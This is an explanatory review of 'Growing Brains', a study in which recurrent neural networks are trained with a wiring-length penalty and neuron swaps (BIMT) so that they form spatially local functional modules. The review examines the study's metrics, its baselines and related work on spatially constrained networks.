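# Growing Brains: modularity in recurrent neural networks trained with a wiring cost, and its use for interpretability

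## Functional and anatomical modularity in recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is a network whose hidden neurons feed back into themselves and one another at each time step, which lets it hold a memory. Neuroscientists use small RNNs as models of brain circuits, but neurons that do similar work tend to sit near each other in a brain, while neurons in an ordinary RNN have no location. In *Growing Brains* (2023), Ziming Liu, Mikail Khona, Ila Fiete and Max Tegmark, all at MIT, tested whether an RNN would develop brain-like regions if its training penalised long connections. They trained RNNs on two sets of small cognitive tasks with brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), which adds such a penalty, and found that neurons with similar functions ended up close together. A standard penalty on connection strength alone did not have this effect. They posted the paper in October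 2023 and took it to two workshops at that year's NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The UniReps workshop gave it a spotlight, and the NeurReps workshop accepted a shorter version, *Growing Brains in Recurrent Neural Networks for Multiple Cognitive Tasks*, which covers only the easier of the two task sets.

The network itself is about as simple as an RNN can be. At each time step it computes

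h(t+1) = φ(W h(t) + W_in u(t) + b)

Here h(t) lists the activities of the hidden neurons at time t, and u(t) lists the inputs. W holds the recurrent weights, with W_ij the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. W_in holds the weights from the inputs to the hidden neurons, and b adds a separate constant to each neuron's total input. The fixed nonlinear function φ acts on each neuron's total separately, for example by replacing negative totals with zero. The weights W_out turn the hidden activities into an output. The diagonal entries W_ii connect each neuron to itself. Neuroscientists call these connections autapses, and a network with no other recurrent connections is surprisingly capable.

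### Twenty tasks with shared parts

The main task set, the 20-Cog-tasks, dates from 2019 and imitates experiments that neuroscientists run on rodents and non-human primates. Every task uses the same inputs. Two rings of input units can each encode a direction, from 0 to 360 degrees, as a bump of activity around the matching unit. The network should normally hold still while a fixation signal is on and respond when it turns off. Another 20 units, one per task, identify the current task by having only its unit on (a one-hot code). The correct response is a direction on a ring of output units. Liu and colleagues use rings of 16 units, which gives 16 × 2 + 20 + 1 = 53 inputs and 17 outputs, one of them for fixation.

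In the task "delayed go", a bump appears on one of the rings, for example at 90 degrees, and then vanishes. After a delay, the fixation signal goes off, and the network should respond at 90 degrees. "Delayed anti" is the same except that the network should respond in the opposite direction, at 270 degrees. "Anti" also reverses the direction but has no delay. Delayed anti therefore requires storing a direction, reversing it and reporting it. Delayed go requires the storing and reporting, and anti requires the reversing and reporting. In other tasks, the network must pick the stronger of two directions, or judge whether two directions separated by a delay match. Twelve of the 20 tasks involve some kind of delay, so they share storage as a subtask.

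People seem to exploit this sort of overlap. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* gives the example of someone who has learned to move their eyes towards a cue, and can then quickly learn to look the opposite way by combining that skill with an "anti" building block learned elsewhere. Liu and colleagues expect something similar of a network. They state, without deriving it, that the optimal solution is to form clusters of neurons specialised to subtasks and share them across tasks.

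### Task variance and the two kinds of modularity

To find such clusters one needs a measure of how much each neuron takes part in each task. The usual one is task variance. Run the trained network on many trials of one task, with different stimuli. At each moment of the trial, compute the variance of a neuron's activity across the trials, and then average over time:

TV_i(A) = average over t of Var_j [h_i(j, t)]

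where h_i(j, t) is the activity of neuron i at time t in trial j of task A. Doing this for all the tasks gives every neuron a profile of 20 numbers.

The analysis then normalises each profile by dividing it by its largest entry. A neuron with variances of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 on three tasks gets the profile 1, 0.5 and 0, and so does a neuron with variances of 0.08, 0.04 and 0, although its variances are ten times smaller. Since normalisation would make nearly silent neurons count as much as busy ones, the analysis keeps only active neurons, those whose task variances sum to more than 0.001. A clustering algorithm, typically k-means, then groups neurons with similar profiles into functional clusters.

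Task variance is a deliberately crude measure. It leaves out what a neuron encodes, so a neuron that responds most to 90 degrees can have the same profile as one that responds most to 270 degrees. A neuron whose activity is identical on every trial of a task scores zero for that task, even if the network would fail without it.

A network has functional modularity when its neurons fall into groups with similar activity across tasks, wherever they are and however they connect. It has anatomical modularity when the members of a functional group are also close together in space and strongly connected to one another. (Liu and colleagues ask for both closeness and strong coupling in their abstract. When they come to measure anatomical modularity, they define it by closeness alone.)

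A network can have functional modularity without anatomical modularity. Suppose six neurons sit in a row, the first three active only in the go tasks and the last three only in the decision tasks, with strong connections within each group. If the row is shuffled and every neuron keeps its connections, no activity changes, because the update equation contains no positions. The two functional groups survive, but the two regions disappear. All 720 orders of the six neurons compute the same thing, so ordinary training does not favour those that keep each group together. With hundreds of neurons, such an order would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Functional groups can also lack strong internal connections. Three neurons that receive the same inputs through similar weights will have similar activity profiles even if they are not connected to each other.

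*Growing Brains* argues that a network that has learned subtasks separately can generalise to a new task by recombining them. This requires groups of neurons that last, and functional groups may be "ephemeral". For example, if the directions on the two rings always move together during training, a neuron driven by one ring will look like a neuron driven by the other. Once the directions vary independently, the neurons will no longer look alike, and the group will disappear. Anatomical modules should last longer. If a module sits in one place, new inputs can reach it easily, and if its neurons connect strongly to one another, those connections remain available for the same computation in a later task. This is plausible, but the paper's experiments do not include a network that moves on to new tasks, so they do not test it.

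### Clusters without connections

An earlier result from two of the same authors illustrates the worry about functional groups. In *Winning the lottery with neural connectivity constraints*, Khona, Chandra and colleagues mainly studied learning speed in RNNs laid out on a sheet, where only neurons within a distance d of each other may connect. At d = 0, W is zero everywhere off the diagonal, so each neuron connects only to itself. This pool of neurons learned the 20-Cog-tasks faster than a fully connected RNN with the same number of neurons, and reached the same final performance. When Khona and colleagues computed task variances for it, they found 12 functional clusters.

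Those clusters cannot be circuits of interacting neurons, since no neuron in the pool can affect any other. To see how the pool manages the tasks at all, consider one neuron with self-weight w, leave out the nonlinearity, and call its total input c. Its activity follows

h(t+1) = w h(t) + c

and for a constant input and a w between 0 and 1 (but below 1) the solution is

h(t) = c/(1−w) + [h(0) − c/(1−w)] wᵗ

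The starting value h(0) fades with a time constant of −1/ln w steps, which is about 1.4 steps for w = 0.5 and about 100 for w = 0.99. At w = 0, the neuron's activity depends only on its current input. At w = 1, the formula no longer applies, and the activity is the starting value plus the sum of all inputs so far. If such a neuron receives an input of 0.3 for one step and nothing afterwards, its activity stays at 0.3 indefinitely. With w = 0.5, it would fall to 0.15, then 0.075, and soon to almost nothing.

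After training, the self-weights in the pool had separated into a group near 0 and a group near 1. Khona and colleagues found that removing the neurons with self-weights near 0 did not reduce performance, but removing those with self-weights near 1 reduced it to chance on every task except the reaction-time versions of go and anti. In those two tasks, the response is due as soon as the stimulus appears, so there is nothing to remember. (Chance is 50% for the four matching tasks, where half the trials are matches.) They also trained a network in which the pool's self-weights were fixed at exactly 1, so training did not change the recurrent weights. It learned all 20 tasks, and faster than the version with trainable self-weights.

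So the 20-Cog-tasks need very little from the recurrent part of the network beyond memory and addition. Khona and colleagues checked this by manually adding the task label's vector to the vectors from the other inputs, with no dynamics, and got correct responses for go and anti. The nonlinearity must still play a role, because in a purely linear system, adding a fixed vector for each task could not make the same stimulus produce opposite responses for every direction.

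The clusters come from the input weights. Because the task label is one-hot, each task adds its own column of W_in as a fixed input to the hidden neurons. Khona and colleagues found that these columns are correlated in blocks that match the task families, so the go tasks, for example, give the neurons similar inputs, as do the anti tasks. If a neuron's label weights keep it silent in the decision tasks and let it respond in the go tasks, its profile will show this pattern, and other neurons with similar label weights will fall in the same cluster.

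Khona and colleagues call this "apparent modularity". That term is slightly too harsh, because different neurons do vary in different tasks, so the autapse pool has functional modularity on the definition above. But it doesn't follow that the neurons in a cluster form a connected module that computes something together. The result is also awkward for *Growing Brains* because an autapse has no length. A network whose only hidden-to-hidden connections were autapses would incur no distance penalty on them, however its neurons were arranged.

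### How far task variance can be trusted

Silencing a cluster tests whether it matters. Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, trained RNNs on five tasks in which the network picks the more valuable of several offers. They clustered the neurons by variance across tasks, much as above, and found one cluster shared by all five tasks, one for the task with three options, and one for the task that presents its offers one after another. Silencing either specialised cluster mainly impaired its own task, and silencing the shared cluster impaired all five, so the clusters have a causal role. But this test would not reveal an autapse pool, because neurons that respond only in the go tasks could be indispensable to those tasks without exchanging any signals. A different experiment by Battista and colleagues separates the two cases. They set all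 the recurrent weights to zero and found that their networks could no longer choose.

Task variance can also miss modules that exist. Suppose two neurons rise and fall together in one task, but in a second task one rises as the other falls. Each neuron varies equally in both tasks, so its profile is flat and shows no specialisation. Yet the sum of their activities varies only in the first task, and the difference varies only in the second. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for this kind of separation in RNNs trained on 11 tasks from the same family as the 20-Cog-tasks. They compared the anti task with a task that requires choosing the stronger of two stimuli, and scored how well they could disable either task without impairing the other.

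How well the tasks separated depended heavily on the activation function φ. With softplus, a smooth function that never goes below zero, 74% of neurons were specialised for one of the two tasks, and removing neurons by their task variance separated the tasks well, with a score of 0.59. With tanh, which squeezes activity into the range from −1 to 1, only 30% were specialised and the score was 0.00. Searching for a better assignment of whole neurons to tasks raised it only to 0.08. When Saha and colleagues instead removed combinations of neurons, the score rose to 0.37 if the combinations had to be at right angles to each other and 0.47 if they did not. They fitted the combinations with the two tasks in mind, and looser rules make a separation easier to find, so the ranking of the methods matters less than the improvement over zero. That improvement is still good evidence that a network can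 separate two tasks without using separate neurons for each.

### A harder set of tasks

The task set was the easiest part of the problem to fix. Khona and colleagues attributed the autapse pool's success to the 20-Cog-tasks being static, since they require holding information but never changing it step by step. They built a harder set, Mod-Cog, by adding two kinds of change.

The first addition is interval estimation. In the 12 tasks with a delay, the length of the delay now varies at random, and the correct response shifts away from the original direction by an amount that depends on that length. The shift can be clockwise or anticlockwise, which gives 24 new tasks. In the delayed go example with a bump at 90 degrees, the network has to track the length of the delay and shift the remembered direction accordingly. The second addition is sequence generation, in which the response starts at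 some direction and then drifts around the ring for the rest of the response period. All 20 original tasks have a version for each direction of drift, which adds 40 more and brings the total to 84, including the originals. Combining both changes would yield another 48 tasks, for 132 in all, but Khona and colleagues left those out of their main experiments. *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* (2025) also uses the set, but describes it as having 82 tasks.

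Autapse pools fail on Mod-Cog, staying below 50% accuracy even when they are about six times larger than the 20-Cog-tasks require. Roughly, an autapse lets a neuron keep its value and add inputs to it, but a drifting direction is most naturally represented by a bump of activity that moves between neighbouring neurons, which must be connected. Khona and colleagues conclude that the tasks require a continuous attractor, a continuous range of stable states along which the activity can move.

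Liu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that autapses can solve the 20-Cog-tasks, so they repeat their experiment on the 84 tasks of Mod-Cog. These tasks are much harder to solve without interactions between neurons, but using them does less to improve the measurement of functional modularity. Mod-Cog also has one-hot task labels and trainable input weights, so two neurons can still share a profile because their label weights are alike, whether or not they work together. Khona and colleagues had called for better measures of functional modularity and left them to future work, but *Growing Brains* again groups neurons by task variance on Mod-Cog.

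## How the wiring cost and neuron swaps work

The shuffled row of six neurons is an example of a symmetry that holds for any RNN with the update equation above. Let P be a permutation matrix that reorders the hidden neurons. Its transpose, Pᵀ, restores the original order. Reordering the neurons replaces W with P W Pᵀ, W_in with P W_in, b with P b, and W_out with W_out Pᵀ. W needs a permutation on both sides because each hidden neuron's row holds its incoming connections and its column holds its outgoing ones, and the two must move together.

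If the relabelled network starts from the reordered activities P h(t), its next state is

φ(P W Pᵀ P h(t) + P W_in u(t) + P b) = φ(P [W h(t) + W_in u(t) + b]) = P h(t+1)

The first step holds because PᵀP leaves any list unchanged, and the second because φ acts on every neuron in the same way. The relabelled network therefore remains a reordered copy of the original at every time step. Its output is the same as the original's, since W_out Pᵀ P h equals W_out h. *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (2023) proves the same result for RNNs with several layers.

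Relabelling the hidden neurons changes neither the task loss, which depends only on the output, nor an L1 penalty, which sums the same absolute values in a different order. Under gradient descent, reordering the initial weights reorders every update in the same way, so training ends with a reordered copy of the same network. Because the initial weights are random and don't depend on position, every arrangement of a trained network is equally likely. With 400 hidden neurons, there are more than 10⁸⁶⁸ arrangements.

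Liu, Gan and Tegmark conjectured in *Seeing is Believing* (May 2023) that this symmetry makes artificial networks less modular than brains. A biological connection has to cross the space between two neurons, which takes energy, volume and time. BIMT, introduced in the same paper, imitates this by giving neurons positions, penalizing weights for their length, and occasionally swapping neurons. The conjecture accounts well for the lack of spatial order, but it does not explain why the connections would fail to form groups, because relabelling neurons leaves any such groups intact.

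### Wiring costs before BIMT

The idea that a wiring cost can produce modules is older than BIMT. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved small feed-forward networks, in which signals pass from layer to layer without loops, through mutation and selection. The task was to detect whether the left and right halves of an eight-pixel input both contained certain patterns. Selection favoured accuracy alone in one condition, and both accuracy and a low connection cost in the other. The connection cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections.

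After 25,000 generations, the networks evolved with the cost had a median modularity score of 0.42, while those evolved without it had a median of 0.18. The score compares the number of connections inside groups with the number expected by chance. The inputs from the two halves fell into separate modules in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it.

Clune and colleagues also tried a cost that counted connections and ignored their length, with similar results. So penalizing the number of connections can alone be enough to divide a network into groups. They then changed the task to reporting whether either half contained a pattern. Networks evolved with the length cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others. This supports the expectation in *Growing Brains* that modules help with new combinations of old subtasks, although the networks were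 tiny and the connection cost still applied after the change.

Clune and colleagues cite an even earlier precedent, a 1992 study by Jacobs and Jordan in which a penalty on connection length made networks that learned, rather than evolved, more modular. They add that a later study did not replicate the effect with other learning algorithms. In the journal version of *Seeing Is Believing* (December 2023), Liu, Gan and Tegmark describe their work as the first to combine the idea with gradient descent "for interpretability". That qualification matters because Jacobs and Jordan had already applied a length penalty to networks that learned.

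### BIMT's penalty and swap procedure

Liu, Gan and Tegmark first applied BIMT mainly to feed-forward networks, on tasks such as fitting formulas, arithmetic and recognising images. They spaced the neurons of each layer evenly along a line of length A and set successive layers a distance y* apart. A weight between a neuron at x and a neuron at x′ in the next layer then has length

d = |x − x′| + y*

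The training loss is the task loss plus λ times the sum of d|w| over all weights, where d is the length of the connection, with a similar penalty of y|b| for each bias. A larger A penalizes sideways connections more heavily. At A = 0, every connection has the same length and the penalty reduces to ordinary L1 regularization. In several experiments, λ was ten times larger for the middle half of training than at the beginning and end.

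This penalty shortens a network's wiring by weakening its long connections, but it never moves a neuron. A network that already depends on a long connection may have no gradual way to replace it. Exchanging two neurons in the same layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, gets around this. The exchange is a permutation, so the task loss stays the same while the lengths change. BIMT searches for useful exchanges as follows:

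1. Give each neuron an importance score, the sum of the absolute values of its incoming and outgoing weights.
2. Select the k neurons with the highest scores in each layer.
3. For each selected neuron, calculate the length cost after an exchange with every other neuron in its layer. Make the exchange that reduces the cost most, or none if no exchange reduces it.
4. Return to gradient descent, and repeat the search after S training steps.

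Liu, Gan and Tegmark used S = 200, with k = 6 for fitting formulas and k = 30 for arithmetic and images. They give the complexity of one search as O(nkL) for L layers of n neurons. A single layer of 400 neurons with k = 30 has about 12,000 candidate exchanges. Each candidate requires adding up the new lengths of both neurons' connections, so the arithmetic grows faster than nkL.

The measured overhead of BIMT varies between studies. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits with and without each part of BIMT. Swaps greatly lengthened training and required almost 1.5 times the memory, and the distance calculation was not the main cause of the delay. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, found that the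 penalty and swaps together increased training time by only 17%, mostly because of the penalty. Their networks had just two hidden layers of 32 neurons, so there were few swaps to evaluate, which may explain the difference.

Soligo and colleagues also tested the separate effects of distance weighting and neuron swaps in networks trained to play small grid-world games. They divided each network into modules twice, once by its weights and once by correlations between its neurons' activities. Both distance weighting and swaps made the weight-based modules more isolated from one another, but only distance weighting brought the two divisions into closer agreement. This makes sense because a swap by itself doesn't change any neuron's activity. It can affect function only later, by changing which weights are penalized most.

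Swaps move neurons only among a fixed set of places. Some restriction of this kind is necessary because neurons that could move freely to reduce the length cost could all gather at one point, where every connection would have zero length. Clune and colleagues avoided this by fixing the inputs and outputs, then calculating the positions that minimized the wiring cost for the neurons in between. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (Mészáros, Knight and colleagues, 2025) instead uses recurrent spiking networks, whose neurons communicate by brief pulses, and sets each signal's delay equal to the distance it travels. The task therefore favours keeping neurons apart, and gradient descent can adjust their positions directly. The length penalty acts only on the weights, so it does not pull the neurons together.

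### The connection cost in a recurrent network

For the recurrent version, Liu and colleagues place 400 hidden neurons on a 20 by 20 grid. The neuron in row i and column j sits at (i/20, j/20). They measure distance along the rows and columns, as one would walk between city blocks, so the distance between neuron (i, j) and neuron (m, n) is

D = (|i − m| + |j − n|)/20

The connection cost is

ℓ_cc = ‖W‖₁ + ‖W_in‖₁ + ‖W_out‖₁ + ‖b‖₁ + ‖b_out‖₁ + A‖D ⊙ W‖₁

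Here ‖·‖₁ means the sum of absolute values, b_out holds the constants added to the outputs, and ⊙ multiplies each weight in W by the matching distance in D. The first five terms are ordinary L1 regularization. The last is the charge for length, and A sets its strength. The total loss is

ℓ = ℓ_pred + λ ℓ_cc

where ℓ_pred is the cross-entropy between the correct and predicted responses, which measures how little probability the network gives to the correct one. Setting λ = 0 gives an ordinary fully connected RNN with no penalty. Setting A = 0 while keeping λ above zero gives plain L1 regularization. These are the two baselines in *Growing Brains*. The main BIMT network uses A = 1 and λ = 10⁻⁵.

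The total penalty on a recurrent weight w between neurons a distance d apart is λ|w|(1 + Ad). With A = 1, the factor in brackets is 1 for a neuron's connection to itself (an autapse) and 1.05 for a connection between adjacent neurons in a row or column. Neurons in opposite corners are 19 rows and 19 columns apart, so their distance is 1.9 and the factor is 2.9. The average factor for a randomly chosen pair of neurons is about 1.67.

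Reducing |w| lowers the penalty by λ(1 + d) per unit, whatever the weight's size. A weight can therefore settle at a nonzero value only where reducing it further would raise the task loss at the same rate. That rate is 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ per unit of weight for a connection between opposite corners and 1.05 × 10⁻⁵ for one between adjacent neurons. The penalty thus increases fairly mildly with length, and a network can keep a long connection that is useful enough.

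The grid also has edges, so a neuron's average distance from the others depends on its position. This distance is about 0.5 near the middle and about 0.95 in a corner. Placing heavily connected neurons towards the middle therefore lowers the wiring cost, whatever those neurons do.

The longer version of *Growing Brains* prints a distance formula that divides by n_h², where n_h = 20 is the number of neurons along one side of the grid. This is almost certainly a misprint. The stated positions imply division by n_h, and the shorter NeurReps version uses n_h. Dividing by n_h² would also put opposite corners only 0.095 apart, yet the paper reports and plots connections at distances of around 0.6. The difference matters for anyone repeating the experiment because, with the printed formula and A = 1, the wiring cost of the longest connection would be less than 10% higher than that of a neuron's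 connection to itself at the same strength.

A related method, the spatially embedded RNN (seRNN), keeps its neurons in fixed positions. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) describes the original version as placing neurons on a three-dimensional grid and scaling the penalty on each recurrent weight by both its length and its "communicability", a measure of how well signals can travel between two neurons over all paths, including indirect ones. An autapse, a neuron's connection to itself, has zero length, so an seRNN does not penalize it, whereas BIMT still applies the ordinary L1 penalty.

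### A swap on three neurons

Suppose neurons 1, 2 and 3 sit on a line at 0, 0.5 and 1, and the only recurrent connection runs from neuron 1 to neuron 3 with weight 1. With A = 1, the length term is 1 × 1 = 1. Swapping neurons 2 and 3 moves neuron 3 to the middle and reduces the length term to 0.5. In W, the weight moves from the third row to the second and stays in the first column. Neuron 3's input weights, bias and output weights move with it, so the network's output does not change. The ordinary L1 penalty on the connection also stays the same, and the total penalty falls from 2λ to 1.5λ.

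Gradient descent cannot move neuron 3. To get the same result, it would have to shrink the weight from neuron 1 to neuron 3, grow one from neuron 1 to neuron 2, and build up neuron 2's input and output weights until it could replace neuron 3. Suppose neuron 2 starts out silent, with no bias and no weights in or out. Adding a small incoming weight would not change the network's output, because neuron 2 has no outgoing weights, and adding a small outgoing weight would not change it either, because neuron 2 has no activity to pass on. Neither change reduces the task loss, but both increase the wiring penalty, so gradient descent leaves these weights at zero. The network is stuck in a local minimum, and swapping the two neurons would get it out.

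Swaps can also get stuck. Suppose ten strongly connected neurons sit together, far from another group to which they have weak connections. Moving all ten closer to that group would reduce the total length, but moving only one would increase it by separating that neuron from the other nine, so BIMT would not make the first move. Finding the best arrangement for a recurrent network is a form of the quadratic assignment problem, which is NP-hard, so it is reasonable to use a method that finds good arrangements without guaranteeing the best one.

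How thoroughly BIMT searches for neuron swaps depends on k and S, but *Growing Brains* gives neither value for its RNNs. The public code repository, *Brain-inspired Modular Training (BIMT)*, lists notebooks for the feed-forward and transformer examples in *Seeing is Believing* but none for an RNN.

### What a neuron's position reflects

In the original feed-forward version of BIMT, the inputs had positions and the weights from them had lengths, so the wiring cost favored placing neurons that read the same input near each other. In the recurrent version, the weights in W_in and W_out still have an ordinary L1 penalty, but it doesn't depend on where a neuron is. Only the recurrent connections affect which position gives a neuron the lowest wiring cost.

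Neurons can share a function without being connected. Two neurons may both respond in the go tasks simply because their task-label weights are similar. If they are connected, moving them closer together reduces the wiring cost. They may also end up close if both have strong connections to the same third neuron. Without such direct or indirect connections, the wiring cost does not bring them together. The autapse pool has no wiring to shorten, so no swap would reduce the cost, and the functional clusters would remain scattered.

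If the neurons in a functional cluster of a BIMT network are closer together than chance would explain, they therefore probably exchange signals or connect to the same neurons, which task variance cannot detect. Heavily connected neurons also tend to end up in the middle of the grid, but this does not explain the clusters well because it happens to neurons of every function.

The reverse inference, from closeness to similarity, is weaker because BIMT brings neurons together when they are connected, and connected neurons need not be alike. In the delayed anti task, for example, a neuron that stores a direction might need a strong connection to one that helps reverse it. BIMT would tend to place them close together even if their task variances put them in different clusters.

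## What the experiments found and what they left unmeasured

In the main run of *Growing Brains*, on the 20-Cog-tasks, only about 100 of the 400 hidden neurons were still active after training, and they sat in the middle of the grid. Liu and colleagues describe the network's performance on the tasks as reasonably good. Active neurons in the same functional cluster sat together in patches, a bit like brain regions on a map, while a network trained with L1 regularization alone had no such patches.

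The empty border is expected, since connecting neurons near the edge has a higher wiring cost. The weights also fell quickly with distance, but a second group of fairly strong connections appeared at a distance of about 0.6, or 12 steps along the rows and columns. Liu and colleagues think these probably link different modules. This is plausible because, if 100 neurons filled a 10 by 10 block, opposite corners would be 18 steps apart, so a connection of 12 steps would cross most of the block and usually end in another patch. Liu and colleagues do not report checking this by looking up the clusters at the two ends of each long connection.

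### Are the clusters really local?

Liu and colleagues measured the patches in two ways, because patches in a picture can mislead. The first metric is the fraction of isolated neurons, which are those with none of their eight grid neighbours in the same functional cluster. The second is the average cluster size. Size must mean spatial extent here, because the comparison shuffles the neurons, which doesn't change how many belong to each cluster. Lower values on both metrics mean more anatomical modularity.

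For comparison, the researchers randomly shuffled the active neurons 10,000 times and recomputed both metrics each time. Excluding the silent neurons mattered because BIMT packs the active neurons into the middle of the grid, and packing alone makes clusters smaller and isolated neurons rarer, whatever the neurons do.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 100 active neurons fill a 10 by 10 block and belong to five clusters of 20. If functions are assigned to places at random, a neuron inside the block has about a 17% chance of being isolated. If the same 100 neurons are scattered over all 400 places, the chance rises to about 67%, because most neighbours are silent. A baseline that shuffled all 400 neurons would therefore make a compact network look highly modular even if its functions were jumbled. Shuffling only the active neurons among the places they already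 occupy removes this advantage.

The BIMT network fell well outside the range of its shuffled copies on both metrics, while the L1 and unregularized networks fell within theirs. The latter is expected from the relabelling symmetry, so those two results mainly confirm that the metrics work. The BIMT network could also have fallen within its range, because connected neurons need not have similar functions.

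The 10,000 shuffles rearrange a trained network, so they show that its layout is very unlikely to be an accident, but not how often training produces such a layout. Liu and colleagues do not say how many networks they trained for each condition, and they report no variation across training runs. By contrast, Khona and colleagues averaged 15 networks with different random seeds for every learning curve. It is somewhat reassuring that the qualitative result recurred when Liu and colleagues changed the layout and the tasks.

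### Error against sparsity

To test whether the wiring penalty made networks worse at their tasks, Liu and colleagues compared Pareto frontiers, which show the lowest error reachable at each level of sparsity. They measured sparsity by the number of active neurons and, separately, by wiring length, the total length of all connections whose weights exceed 0.01 in magnitude. On the square grid, BIMT had a better frontier than L1 regularization on both measures.

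The count of active neurons is stronger evidence than wiring length because it does not depend on how the neurons are arranged. BIMT trains directly for short wiring and L1 does not, so comparing wiring lengths favours BIMT from the start. Some of the difference in length may also reflect only where the neurons are placed, since swapping neurons after training could shorten an L1 network's wiring without changing its outputs. Liu and colleagues do not report a comparison with an L1 network rearranged this way.

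BIMT's advantage over L1 disappeared in the other two settings. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues placed the hidden neurons along a line and trained the network on the same 20 tasks. The second metric was now the variance of positions within each cluster. The clusters were again more local than in shuffled networks, but BIMT's frontier was similar to L1's. They also used a line for the 84 Mod-Cog tasks. The network did well on most of them and its clusters were local, but the two frontiers were again similar.

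The abstract nevertheless claims "superior performance" over L1 in balancing accuracy and sparsity, without limiting the claim to the square grid. The claim holds in one of three comparisons, and that one uses tasks that neurons can solve without exchanging signals. The caption to the Mod-Cog results claims more modestly that anatomical modularity need not reduce performance or sparsity, which fits all three. The first two comparisons used the same tasks, so the layout may explain why the advantage vanished on the line, where a neuron has two immediate neighbours instead of the grid's four. Without repeated runs, though, ordinary variation between networks is hard to rule out. The experiments also don't show how BIMT would compare with L1 on Mod-Cog in two dimensions.

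### Does local wiring help performance?

Khona and colleagues had already tested local wiring on Mod-Cog more directly, by training networks that allow connections only up to a distance d. The table gives their results after 10,000 training steps.

| Network | Performance | Nonzero recurrent weights |
|---|---|---|
| Local wiring, 2,500 neurons, d = 6 | 0.799 | 282,000 |
| Local wiring, 2,500 neurons, d = 10 | 0.815 | 792,000 |
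| Fully connected, 676 neurons | 0.69 | 457,000 |
| Fully connected, 2,500 neurons | 0.71 | 6,250,000 |
| L1, 2,500 neurons, λ = 10⁻⁴ | 0.59 | 65,100 |
| L1, 2,500 neurons, λ = 10⁻⁶ (best of four strengths) | 0.73 | 687,000 |

At a distance of d = 10, local wiring beat the best L1 network by more than eight percentage points with a similar number of recurrent weights. But the distance has to be chosen well, because networks with a very small d did no better than fully connected ones.

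But locality explains little of the gain. Khona and colleagues also trained networks with fixed random connections, keeping the same number of incoming connections per neuron as in the local version. For most sizes, these did almost as well. Among mixtures of local and random wiring, performance did not vary significantly after 1,000 steps, and purely local wiring was only slightly ahead after 2,000. Random wiring did slightly worse when each neuron had few connections, and the researchers suspect this was because it left some neurons cut off from the rest.

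Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training a sparse network from the start. BIMT, like L1, begins with every connection available and weakens them during training, so the figures for local wiring do not indicate how BIMT would perform. The random networks learned these tasks quickly without any spatial order.

### What the metrics leave out

Neither metric contains a single weight, so they test whether functionally similar neurons are close together but not whether they are strongly connected.

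There is indirect evidence that strong connections are concentrated inside clusters. If these connections are mostly short and clusters are compact, many of them should fall inside a cluster. But a short connection can also cross the border between two clusters, and the second peak at 0.6 may consist of such connections. A direct test would compute the share of total absolute weight that lies inside clusters and compare it with the share after shuffling the cluster labels. Given the trained network, this would take a few lines of code.

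The clusters are defined by task variance, so even on Mod-Cog, a local cluster is only a group of neurons that vary in the same tasks. The experiments do not show that the group performs a subtask. Silencing one cluster at a time and recording which tasks fail, as Battista and colleagues did for economic choice, would help test this. Liu and colleagues report neither a lesion test of this kind nor a test of learning new tasks.

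*Growing Brains* always uses the length penalty and neuron swaps together, so its experiments also leave open whether the penalty is needed to produce the local patches. One test would be to apply only the swaps to a finished L1 network. If its functional clusters became local, the connections inside them must already have been strong, and the penalty was not needed. If the clusters stayed scattered, the penalty must change a network's internal organisation during training. Soligo and colleagues separated the two in feed-forward networks, but the answer may differ in recurrent ones.

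The title also uses the term "co-emergence". Liu and colleagues describe networks at the end of training, so their results don't show whether functional groups and spatial patches formed at the same time or one after the other.

### Other networks with spatial constraints

Independent work supports the basic finding that training with a wiring cost makes networks spatially organised. Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023) trained the original seRNNs in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links*. Functionally similar neurons grouped together in space, and the networks became modular and "small-world", with tightly connected neighbourhoods and short paths across the whole network. Single neurons also responded to combinations of task variables, a property called mixed selectivity, so spatial grouping does not require each neuron to respond to only one variable.

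The seRNN penalty depends on communicability as well as length, so it is hard to tell how much distance contributes by itself. In *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024) compared seRNNs with L1 networks at many penalty strengths, training 1,000 networks of ordinary neurons and 100 of spiking neurons in each group. They calculated modularity from the weights, which the metrics in *Growing Brains* don't do, but their score ignores where the neurons are. The seRNNs scored higher in both kinds of network, but the L1 networks also became more modular as they trained. A general pressure towards few connections can evidently produce some grouping, much as Clune and colleagues found when they penalized connections regardless of length.

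*Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* tested the components of the penalty separately, with 20 training runs for each of eleven variants. On a task that requires remembering a goal and then choosing a direction, a length penalty on an artificial grid gave an accuracy of 0.628, against 0.625 for plain L1. Both variants performed at chance on the other two tasks. A length cost on a grid therefore gave no advantage in accuracy here either, though multiplying weights by distance also changes the overall strength of the penalty, and the study held its coefficient fixed. Modularity was strongest in networks that combined the real positions of mouse neurons with a communicability penalty.

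In a more recent experiment, brain-like geometry appeared to reduce accuracy substantially. Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, trained networks of 100 neurons, each representing a region of the left half of the human cortex. The networks had to remember a stimulus and respond when it reappeared among distractors. Unconstrained networks reached 92.0% accuracy and networks with brain geometry reached 75.9%, where chance was 33%.

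Most of that gap comes from restrictions on where inputs could enter and outputs could leave. In the spatial networks, inputs could enter only through 14 visual regions and outputs could leave only through 27 association regions. A third group with these restrictions but no brain geometry reached just 74.3%. Adding the geometry to the restrictions therefore did not reduce accuracy, and it shortened learning from about 21,000 training epochs to about 12,000. Unconstrained networks needed about 4,000. The experiment did not measure how geometry alone affects accuracy or learning time, because no group had geometry with unrestricted inputs and outputs.

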